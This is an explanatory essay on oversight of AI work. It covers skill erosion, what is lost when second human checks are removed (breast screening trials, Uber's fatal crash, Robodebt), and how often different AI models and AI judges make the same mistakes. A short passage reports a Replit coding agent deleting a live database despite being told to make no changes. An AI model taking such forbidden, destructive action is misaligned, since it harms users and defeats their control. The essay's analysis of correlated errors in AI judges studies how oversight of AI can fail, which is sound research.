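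Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that hand-flying skills can decline too. They had 126 airline pilots fly an approach to landing manually, using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Pilots can fly less precisely than they used to and still fly well enough, so these results don't necessarily contradict Casner and colleagues.

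If office work resembles flying, the skills most at risk are those an overseer needs. A lawyer who stops drafting will probably still be able to write a clear sentence ten years later, much as the pilots could still handle the controls. The greater risk would be losing the ability to notice that a clause contradicts an earlier concession, which is more like noticing that an instrument has failed. However, pilots usually notice within minutes if they have flown an approach badly, and they train regularly in simulators. Most lawyers have neither advantage, so the evidence from pilots may understate the problem in legal work.

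A group of accountants forgot more than the pilots did. They had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for over ten years. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that when the system was taken away, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the accountants no longer remembered how to do several routine tasks. Unlike the Polish doctors, they had presumably had very little unaided practice during that time. This is a single case and doesn't show how many errors resulted. But it is evidence that an office can lose a skill and keep working as long as the system runs.

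### Where future overseers will come from

Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems, also worries about people at the start of their careers. Junior programmers, accountants and lawyers used to learn by doing simple tasks that AI can now do. Bainbridge reported the same worry about later generations of plant operators.

Such a decline would appear slowly. Suppose a company has 30 lawyers, and each year one retires and is replaced by someone who never learned to read a contract without AI. After five years, 25 of the 30 can still do it, and the company is unlikely to notice a problem. After 15 years, only half can. By then AI may be so much better that 15 are more than enough, but the company would be relying on a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, training lawyers to do it would take years.

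*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why data on AI use can't show whether AI is eroding learning. Companies can see how people use the skills they already have, but not whether new people are acquiring them. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups and over short periods. The paper says that nobody has the tools to find out whether AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, and does not claim that it is.

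Junior hiring figures would only partly show whether a profession is still training people who can catch errors. A law firm could hire as many graduates as ever but have them spend their days approving AI drafts, so that it had just as many lawyers but fewer who could check work competently. Another firm could hire half as many and teach them well. Employers also cut junior jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a weak economy. A better measure would be how well each year's new staff find planted errors without AI after, say, two years in the job.

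What people say about their own skills depends a good deal on what they are asked. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, which develops and sells AI tools, about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Of these, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents. Many said they had learned new skills with AI. Because the question was about gains, developers had little reason to mention skills they had lost, so the survey is good evidence of new skills but almost no evidence about old ones.

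In an American survey that Lenharo cites, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. These fears don't show that skills have been lost, but people may have some idea of how AI affects their skills, since Shen and Tamkin's programmers correctly felt that they had learned more when they worked without it.

### Help that leaves people able to work alone

Some people keep what they gain from AI after it stops helping them. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during live chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. When it was down, agents who had been using it kept some of the improvement. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical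 robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still outperformed the control group in three sessions without the guidance.

Tsipursky suggests that the support agents learned because they could edit a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and try again with the next customer. The surgical trainees also made every stitch themselves. Students who copy a finished solution do none of this. No study has randomly varied all these conditions, so this is still a guess, but it fits the results for the guided tutor and for the programmers who asked for explanations.

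Designers can discourage copying without taking the AI away. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that prompted people to think about when to rely on the AI led them to take fewer answers from it, and they later did about as well without AI as people who had never had it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more help when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though some of them may have asked because they were already struggling.

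Most of these designs preserve people's skills but don't improve them. The guided tutor and the feedback both left people about as skilled as they would have been without AI. That may be enough for an employer, since staff benefit from the tool now and keep the ability to do the work themselves. But tools that protect skill usually take more effort or time to use, and a manager who measures only current output will be tempted to turn the protections off.

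The randomised trials show fairly convincingly that AI can lower learners' unaided performance, at least for a short time, when it supplies finished answers, but mostly doesn't when it makes them do the thinking. Experts' unaided performance fell in one study, but nobody has isolated the cause. That would take a trial that randomly gives AI to some experts, then tests both groups without it on planted errors. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* describes a trial that comes close. Junior and expert patent lawyers draft sections of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI, and do so again three months later. Raters judge the quality without knowing which work was done with AI.

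## What happens when a second human check is removed

Some checks in an organisation happen without anyone being assigned to do them. In the legal department from the earlier example, two lawyers were assigned to read every contract, but the paralegal who drafted it was also checking it without being asked. Filling in the delivery date meant opening the purchase order, and the paralegal occasionally noticed that its price differed from the one in the supplier's quote.

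Retyping, handing over and rewriting work can also expose errors. A clerk who copies a paper form into a computer has to look at every field, and may notice that the applicant's birth year is given as 1887. A nurse who hands over a patient at the end of a shift has to explain the treatment to a colleague, who may ask why the dose has doubled. A senior lawyer who rewrites a junior's clause to improve the wording may also find an error in its substance.

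Cost calculations rarely include these checks because they usually value people by what they produce. Suppose a paralegal spends half an hour drafting each contract, or 500 hours a year, at $60 an hour. A tool that drafts equally well seems to save $30,000 a year. But suppose the paralegal also notices ten conflicting prices a year and settles each with a phone call, and that one in ten would otherwise have led to a $50,000 dispute. Losing that check would cost an average of $50,000 a year. The loss is easy to miss because nobody recorded the phone calls, and the dispute may arise two years later and be paid for from another budget.

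Replacing a clerk with a direct electronic transfer may prevent more errors than it lets through, because a person who retypes ten thousand numbers will get some of them wrong. A manager could find out whether it would by asking staff to record, for a month before the change, every correction they make and every query they raise with a colleague.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus used separately written programs in its A320 family of aircraft so that one could catch another's faults. Boeing decided against this for its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication, an informal check, as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

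### Why two independent checkers miss the same things

Airbus's method relies on separate programs failing on different cases. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when this happens. They define the difficulty of a case x, written θ(x), as the share of programs failing on x among all those people might write for the job. For contracts, it would be the share of competent lawyers who would miss a particular error.

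Two checkers chosen independently both fail on case x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all cases, the share that both miss is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. It is zero only if every case is equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee prove that the failures are independent only then. For two equally good checkers, the variance equals the term r·p(1 − p) in the earlier formula. In the earlier example of two lawyers, a few subtle errors were enough to make their misses overlap.

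Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly and failures occur only in the other 1%. One program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.37%, compared with about 0.003% if their failures were independent, so the second program catches only 36% of the first one's failures.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Yet when they combined versions in threes and took the majority answer, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some trios were less reliable than some single versions.

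A second checker helps more if the two checkers find different cases hard. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between how hard cases are for one checker and how hard they are for the other, which can be negative. Suppose half the errors in contracts are wrong cross-references and half are foolish commercial terms. The first lawyer misses 18% of the wrong cross-references and 2% of the foolish terms. The table compares three possible second checkers for that lawyer.

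| Second checker | Misses wrong cross-references | Misses foolish terms | Misses overall | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another lawyer | 18% | 2% | 10% | 1.64% |
| A good tool | 2% | 18% | 10% | 0.36% |
| A mediocre tool | 5% | 35% | 20% | 0.80% |

The mediocre tool misses twice as many errors as the second lawyer when each works alone. But the first lawyer and the tool together miss half as many errors as the two lawyers together.

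AI and radiologists seem to miss different kinds of tumours. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI tended to overlook very small tumours without calcium deposits, while radiologists more often missed larger tumours with them.

### When the reader sees the computer's answer

The table assumes that the lawyer reads as carefully with a tool as without one. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003), Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi of City University London examined what happens if this kind of assumption is wrong. They treated a radiologist and a computer that marks suspicious areas on mammograms as a single system. In their first model, the radiologist searches the image alone and then looks at the computer's marks, so the system misses a cancer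 only if both overlook it. They decided that they couldn't count on radiologists to work like this, and preferred a model in which the radiologist has one miss rate for cancers that the computer marks and another for cancers that it doesn't.

Their illustrative numbers, which do not describe any real product, show why the difference matters.

| Cancers | Share of all cancers | Computer misses | Reader misses when the computer marks the cancer | Reader misses when it doesn't |
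|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Together, the reader and computer miss 18.9% of cancers. If engineers cut the computer's misses on easy cancers by 90%, the total falls only to 18.7%, because the reader's result on those cancers depends little on the computer. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers the total to 17.1%. Even with a perfect computer, the pair would still miss 16.6%, because the reader would dismiss some of the cancers it marked. Strigini and colleagues warn that such predictions hold only for small improvements, because readers may pay less attention as the computer gets better.

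An average can also hide harm to the best readers. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without a computer aid. The original study had found no significant average effect. With the aid, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, but the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). This is more a reason to look for the effect elsewhere than proof of it, because the result for the best readers rests on only six people and 15 difficult cancers, and the researchers defined the groups after seeing the data.

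### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that an organisation can safely remove a human check comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026).

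In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which fits the 44% reduction in reading that an interim analysis found.

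The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind the published rates.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
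| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed narrowly. A difference this size could easily be chance (p = 0.41), though ecancer presents it as a reduction that the AI achieved. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

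The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. Finding them still raises the measured sensitivity, because a cancer still undiagnosed at the end of the follow-up does not count as missed.

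MASAI also removed most second readings and gave the remaining readers a new aid at the same time. The software's marks may now help the first reader find cancers that the second reader used to catch. The trial therefore supports making both changes together, and doesn't show that a hospital could safely cut the second reader without adding the software. Gommers told ecancer, "Our study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

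The arrangement follows the logic of the case-difficulty model by keeping two readers for cases the software scores as high risk. It is weakest when the software scores a cancer as low risk, because that cancer gets no second reader and probably no mark. The software's mistake therefore also removes the second human check that might have caught it. A fault that lowered every score would remove that check for all the women at once.

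MASAI did not test a fault like that, but smaller changes do happen. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an X-ray manufacturer's software upgrade changed an AI system's performance.

The trial also did not test years of use, since it enrolled women for only about 20 months. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI, which may not be true of the people who replace them. Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the trial used one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0. It also used only one type of mammography machine. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants hospitals that adopt AI to continuously monitor how its effects vary over time.

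Programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains in everyday use. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports detection rates of 8.2 per 1,000 with AI and 7.0 without it in Denmark, and 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women. Neither programme assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

### When AI takes the second reader's place

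In MASAI, the AI determined how many people would read a scan. Other researchers have made the AI one of the two readers. If its reading differs from the radiologist's, other people settle the case, a step called *arbitration*. In a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues, one radiologist and an AI system found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. Sossavi and colleagues add that this arrangement needed 38% more arbitration.

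Warren and colleagues took past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres and replaced the second reader's recorded opinion with that of a Google AI system. They then had 22 professionals, working in pairs, arbitrate whenever the centre's rules required it.

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the centre arbitrates | Disagreements about recalling a woman | Every recommendation to recall |
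| Change in ordinary human readings | −50% | −50% |
| Arbitrations with two human readers | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations with one human and the AI | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Change in arbitrations | +142% | +22% |

Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. Weighting the counts in the table this way gives a saving of about a third at each centre, so their estimate may include other adjustments. Either way, the centres would save less than half their readers' time. The AI also could not handle 8.7% of the original sample, including women with breast implants, and these cases would still need two human readers.

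Pairing one human reader with AI ended up about as accurate as using two human readers, though the pair with AI flagged more cancers at first. Warren and colleagues had data on which women developed cancer over the following three years. Either the first reader or the AI flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%.

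The arbitrators had overruled the AI for 93 women who did have cancer. They had some reason to, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location the researchers knew. The arbitrators also rightly overruled the AI 2,307 times when it flagged a woman without cancer for recall. They may be rejecting some of the AI's best detections, but without them the AI would have sent many more healthy women for tests.

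Sossavi and colleagues tested whether radiologists treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. Four radiologists each read mammograms of 220 women after seeing a first reader's marks. The researchers decided at random whether those marks came from the AI or from one of five radiologists, and whether to reveal the source. With the correctness of the first opinion held constant, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14, confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Radiologists also corrected more of the first reader's mistakes when they knew the source (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%).

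This seems to conflict with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong AI ratings misled even very experienced radiologists. One difference is that Sossavi's second readers had information about the AI's accuracy and common failures before they began. Another is that they mostly corrected false alarms, where they could examine a marked spot and reject it. A cancer that the first reader missed has no mark to check. For human and AI first readers combined, the second readers overturned 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found the cancer in 20 of the 52 cases where the first reader had missed it (38%).

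Even with the second readers' extra scrutiny, final decisions were right less often when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI raised so many more false alarms that the second readers could not remove them all. The study was small, and its rate of 95 cancers among 220 women, far higher than in any screening programme, may have kept the readers unusually alert.

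### The empty seat in Uber's test car

Uber removed the second person from its self-driving test cars with much less evidence. Each car used to carry one employee who watched the road, ready to take over, and another who noted how the system behaved. In October 2017, after fitting a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, Uber switched to one employee who did both. On March 18, 2018, one of its cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

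The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change made it discard her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show.

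The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Nothing else in the car was set up to compensate for an inattentive one. Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the radars in Volvo's and Uber's systems might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the woman's movements, that braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber also filmed its operators, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely watched the videos.

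The tablet could reasonably replace the second employee for taking notes, but the NTSB points out that this person also helped detect hazards and, just by being there, reminded the first operator to do the job properly. Uber had also encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, but an operator working alone has no colleague in the car to do so.

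Nobody can know whether a second employee would have saved the woman's life. In Skitka's flight experiment, pairs of students missed about as many events as students working alone, and a second employee busy with notes might not have seen her either. But the operator was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed that.

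Uber restored the second employee when it resumed testing in December 2018. It also left Volvo's braking system on and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Governments that let software decide

Two governments went further and used software to accuse people of owing money without anyone examining the case first. Both systems were older and rule-based, so these cases provide little evidence of how well a modern AI model would decide. They are better evidence of what can happen when no one checks a system's decisions.

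Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Staff had previously investigated when someone's tax records did not match the income they had reported each fortnight. The scheme instead spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and left them to disprove the resulting debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so their truthful reports of no income looked false. The government pursued more than 400,000 people over such debts before conceding in court in 2019 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for them. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

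The rule failed every time earnings were uneven, but a caseworker with the person's payslips would have understood them in a minute. In the case-difficulty model, a human check is most valuable in cases like these, because people can easily handle what is hard for the machine.

In 2013, Michigan began using software called MiDAS to identify unemployment insurance fraud. A later state review found that about 85% of the fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a person took some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not an exact measure of what people contributed. The error rate was high even with a person involved, perhaps because staff did not judge cases independently once the software had flagged them.

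### AI-written code

Software teams now face a similar choice about code. Traditionally, a second programmer reads each change before it goes live. This review catches bugs, makes the author explain the change, and gives the team a second person who understands it. If an AI writes the change and another AI reviews it, the team may catch as many bugs as before but have nobody who can repair the program in an emergency.

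A review by the model that wrote the change may add little, as when an agent tests its own code. In the case-difficulty model, the same cases are then hard for both writer and reviewer, so the covariance is about as high as it can be.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an application that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building with it. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it could run the command without anyone's approval. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects customers even without human review. One incident is not enough to estimate how often unreviewed AI work causes damage, and human programmers have deleted live databases too.

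### Testing a check before removing it

In breast screening, unlike in most workplaces, researchers can count the misses, because a dangerous cancer that every reader misses usually shows itself eventually. Robodebt had no equivalent, because its software treated people who could not find old payslips the same as people who owed money. Sweden also tried the new arrangement on half the women while the other half still had two readers, so comparing the groups would have revealed a rise in missed cancers, whereas Uber learned of the risk from a fatal crash.

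Few employers have enough cases to copy MASAI. Its main result depends on 175 interval cancers found among more than 100,000 women. If serious errors got past the final check in 1% of contracts, the legal department would need 17,500 contracts to see 175 such errors, which would take more than 17 years. A large software company makes enough changes to run such a trial. It could assign human reviewers to a random half of its low-risk changes, then count the faults found in each half over the next six months.

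The legal department could get an answer sooner by planting errors in drafts. A hundred planted errors would be enough to distinguish an arrangement that misses 10% of errors from one that misses 30%. They should include a few purchase orders that don't match the supplier's quote, because those are the mistakes the paralegal used to catch.

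## How often different AI models make the same mistakes

A legal department could replace its second lawyer with a second AI tool from a different company. The benefit depends on r, the correlation between the two tools' errors. Researchers have compared hundreds of language models and found that their errors overlap much more than they would by chance, even when different companies built the models.

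### Why plain agreement misleads

High agreement between two models can simply mean that both are accurate. Suppose each model gets 90% of questions right, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If each model were right only half the time, their results would match on 50%.

*Error consistency* removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

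k = (observed matches − expected matches) ÷ (1 − expected matches)

If the results of the two 90% models match on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. For the two weaker models, the same 91% match would give a k of 0.82. When two models are equally accurate, k equals r.

Error consistency treats two wrong answers as a match even when they differ. If two tools misread a payment term, one as 60 days and the other as 90, someone comparing them will notice that something is wrong, but not if both read it as 60. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a measure called CAPA, which has the same form as k but counts only identical answers as agreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers count as similar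 even if their top choices differ. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would.

Kim and colleagues used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. If a question has three wrong options, this would happen a third of the time by chance.

### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

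Kim and colleagues applied this measure to the published results of two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and the other, called HELM, run by Stanford University.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above the chance rate | 100% | 97.5% |

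More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, while coming from the same company added 6.6 and sharing a base architecture added 7.6.

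Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were almost identical. Both models were wrong on the same 22% or so of the HELM questions, roughly 3,100, and they gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related, so a customer who bought both as a safeguard could not have told from the labels how similar they were.

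Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers.

Better models can fail together less often even when their errors are more correlated, because they make fewer errors in total. Suppose two models each miss 20% of errors, and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.3. They will both miss the same error 8.8% of the time. If their successors each miss 5% with an r of 0.6, that figure falls to 3.1%. The newer pair is safer, but its second model catches only 38% of the first one's misses, compared with 56% for the older pair. A company that has improved its main tool should therefore expect the backup to catch a smaller share of that tool's misses.

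### Hard questions, wrong answer keys and lucky guesses

Different AI models sometimes make the same mistake because the wrong answer would tempt anyone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. The vote would fail in the same way whether the models share a quirk or the question is misleading. But if human lawyers make the same mistakes, replacing them with AI makes errors less independent by a smaller amount than the 87% suggests.

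Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how hard a question is and how close a wrong answer is to the right one. Goel and colleagues examined difficulty and found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

Mistakes in the answer key may also make models appear to share errors. When good models all give the right answer to a mislabelled question, the test records a shared error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found faulty labels that newer tests had inherited from older ones, including some from MMLU-Pro, which Goel and colleagues used.

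Errors in the answer key matter more as models become more accurate. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, they cause about 5% of the apparent errors of a model whose true accuracy is 70%, but half of those of a model whose true accuracy is 98%. Measured agreement would therefore rise as models improve, even if their real errors stayed independent. This is probably a minor problem for Goel and colleagues, who chose tests on which even the best models still made many mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for the problem directly in a test of rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

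Models might also give the same wrong answer because they favor the same answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found such a preference across 24 models, though it came mostly from one very small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for letter preferences and still found, in a tiny sample, that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer about twice as often as chance would predict. They did so on 10 of the 15 science questions that both got wrong.

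Multiple-choice tests can also hide joint failures, because with enough models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with and without answer options. With options, there was no question that every model got wrong. Without them, all the models got the same 10 questions wrong. Five AI judges graded the answers without options, and they may have shared some mistakes too. But Chen also found joint failures in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A lawyer's tool usually has to write an answer, so the version without options is closer to real work.

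### Twenty employers with twenty models

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 models to rate 60 CVs against job descriptions. In the simulation, up to 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants that its model rates highest.

If each of the 20 firms independently picked a random quarter of applicants to interview, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. With 20 different models, about 20% got none. An applicant's chance of getting at least one interview was therefore about the same as with five or six firms choosing at random.

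Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, and 20 excellent recruiters would all have rejected them too. The 0.3% figure comes from random choice, which no employer wants, so the gap between 0.3% and 20% is an upper limit on the harm. A better comparison would be 20 human recruiters reading the same CVs, which the simulation did not include. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that correlated biases in language models put some applicants at higher risk of exclusion than others.

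Kim and colleagues ran another version with 30 firms, each with one job. As Peng and Garg had predicted, applicants who found jobs ended up at firms they liked better when every firm used the same model. The firms hired the best people, as rated by humans, when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models made more similar choices than randomly selected models did, but they were accurate enough to make up for it.

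### Why adding more models stops helping

When several models estimate a number, such as the cost of a supplier's failure, a company can average their answers. Let each model's error have variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation r, so that their covariance is rσ². The variance of the average of N errors is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − r)σ²/N + rσ²

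Adding models shrinks (1 − r)σ²/N towards zero but doesn't change rσ², which doesn't depend on N. The table shows the typical error (the standard deviation) of the average when each model is typically off by $10,000.

| Models averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $7,071 | $7,746 | $8,660 |
| 5 | $4,472 | $6,000 | $7,746 |
| 20 | $2,236 | $4,899 | $7,246 |
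| No limit | $0 | $4,472 | $7,071 |

At r = 0.5, twenty models do worse than two independent ones.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross and colleagues, tested this formula on AI traders. Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied an asset's price relative to its real value, its recent price movements and analysts' views. The researchers subtracted the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. The leftover variance was 0.021 for a single model, and 0.010 of that would remain however many models were averaged, which implies an r of about 0.5. The formula gives a variance of 0.0116 for the average of seven such models, so the first few provide almost all the possible benefit.

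This experiment is the source of the earlier finding that capability predicts correlated behaviour better than a shared company does. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the 21 pairs analysed come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. Ross and colleagues also note that a leftover trade can be a sensible response to something other than the price gap, so they measured similar behaviour, which does not always mean similar mistakes.

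An answer from a different model adds more than another answer from the same one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the errors of two answers from one model had a correlation of about 0.9 on three of four data sets, compared with about 0.6 for two different models. Chen found that three different models of similar quality beat three answers from the best of them by 2.7 percentage points on average. When the models differed in quality, though, majority votes usually did worse than the best model in the group.

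Even a full set of pairwise correlations can't show how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose a company uses three AI tools on four equally common kinds of contract. All three tools fail on one kind, and only one tool fails on each of the other three, a different tool each time. Every tool then fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if their failures were independent. But all three fail together on one contract in four, while three independent tools would do so on one in eight.

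Chen found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. Seventeen failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and a few could be errors in the answer key. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. The newer models may solve many of these problems, but that wouldn't show whether their remaining errors are more independent.

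### AI judges of AI work

Companies increasingly use one model to grade another's work because human graders are slow and expensive. Suppose the judge model can answer 80% of questions correctly, and it grades a weaker model that answers 60% correctly, all within the same 80%. Both models are then wrong on the remaining 20% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, the judge marks these answers as correct because they match its own. They make up 12% of all answers, so the weaker model scores 72% instead of 60%.

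A judge underrates a model that is better than itself. Suppose the model correctly answers the 80% of questions that the judge gets right, plus another 10%. The judge marks that 10% as wrong. Even with some shared errors counted as correct, the model scores 86% instead of 90%. On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models, especially those related to the judge, and underrated stronger ones. An AI judge could therefore understate how much a new model has improved, as well as hide its mistakes.

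Using a judge from another company doesn't remove the bias. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

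Several judges together are worth much less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, 100 people had also given an answer, and the most common one counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Setting the variance formula equal to that of n independent judges gives

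n = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)r]

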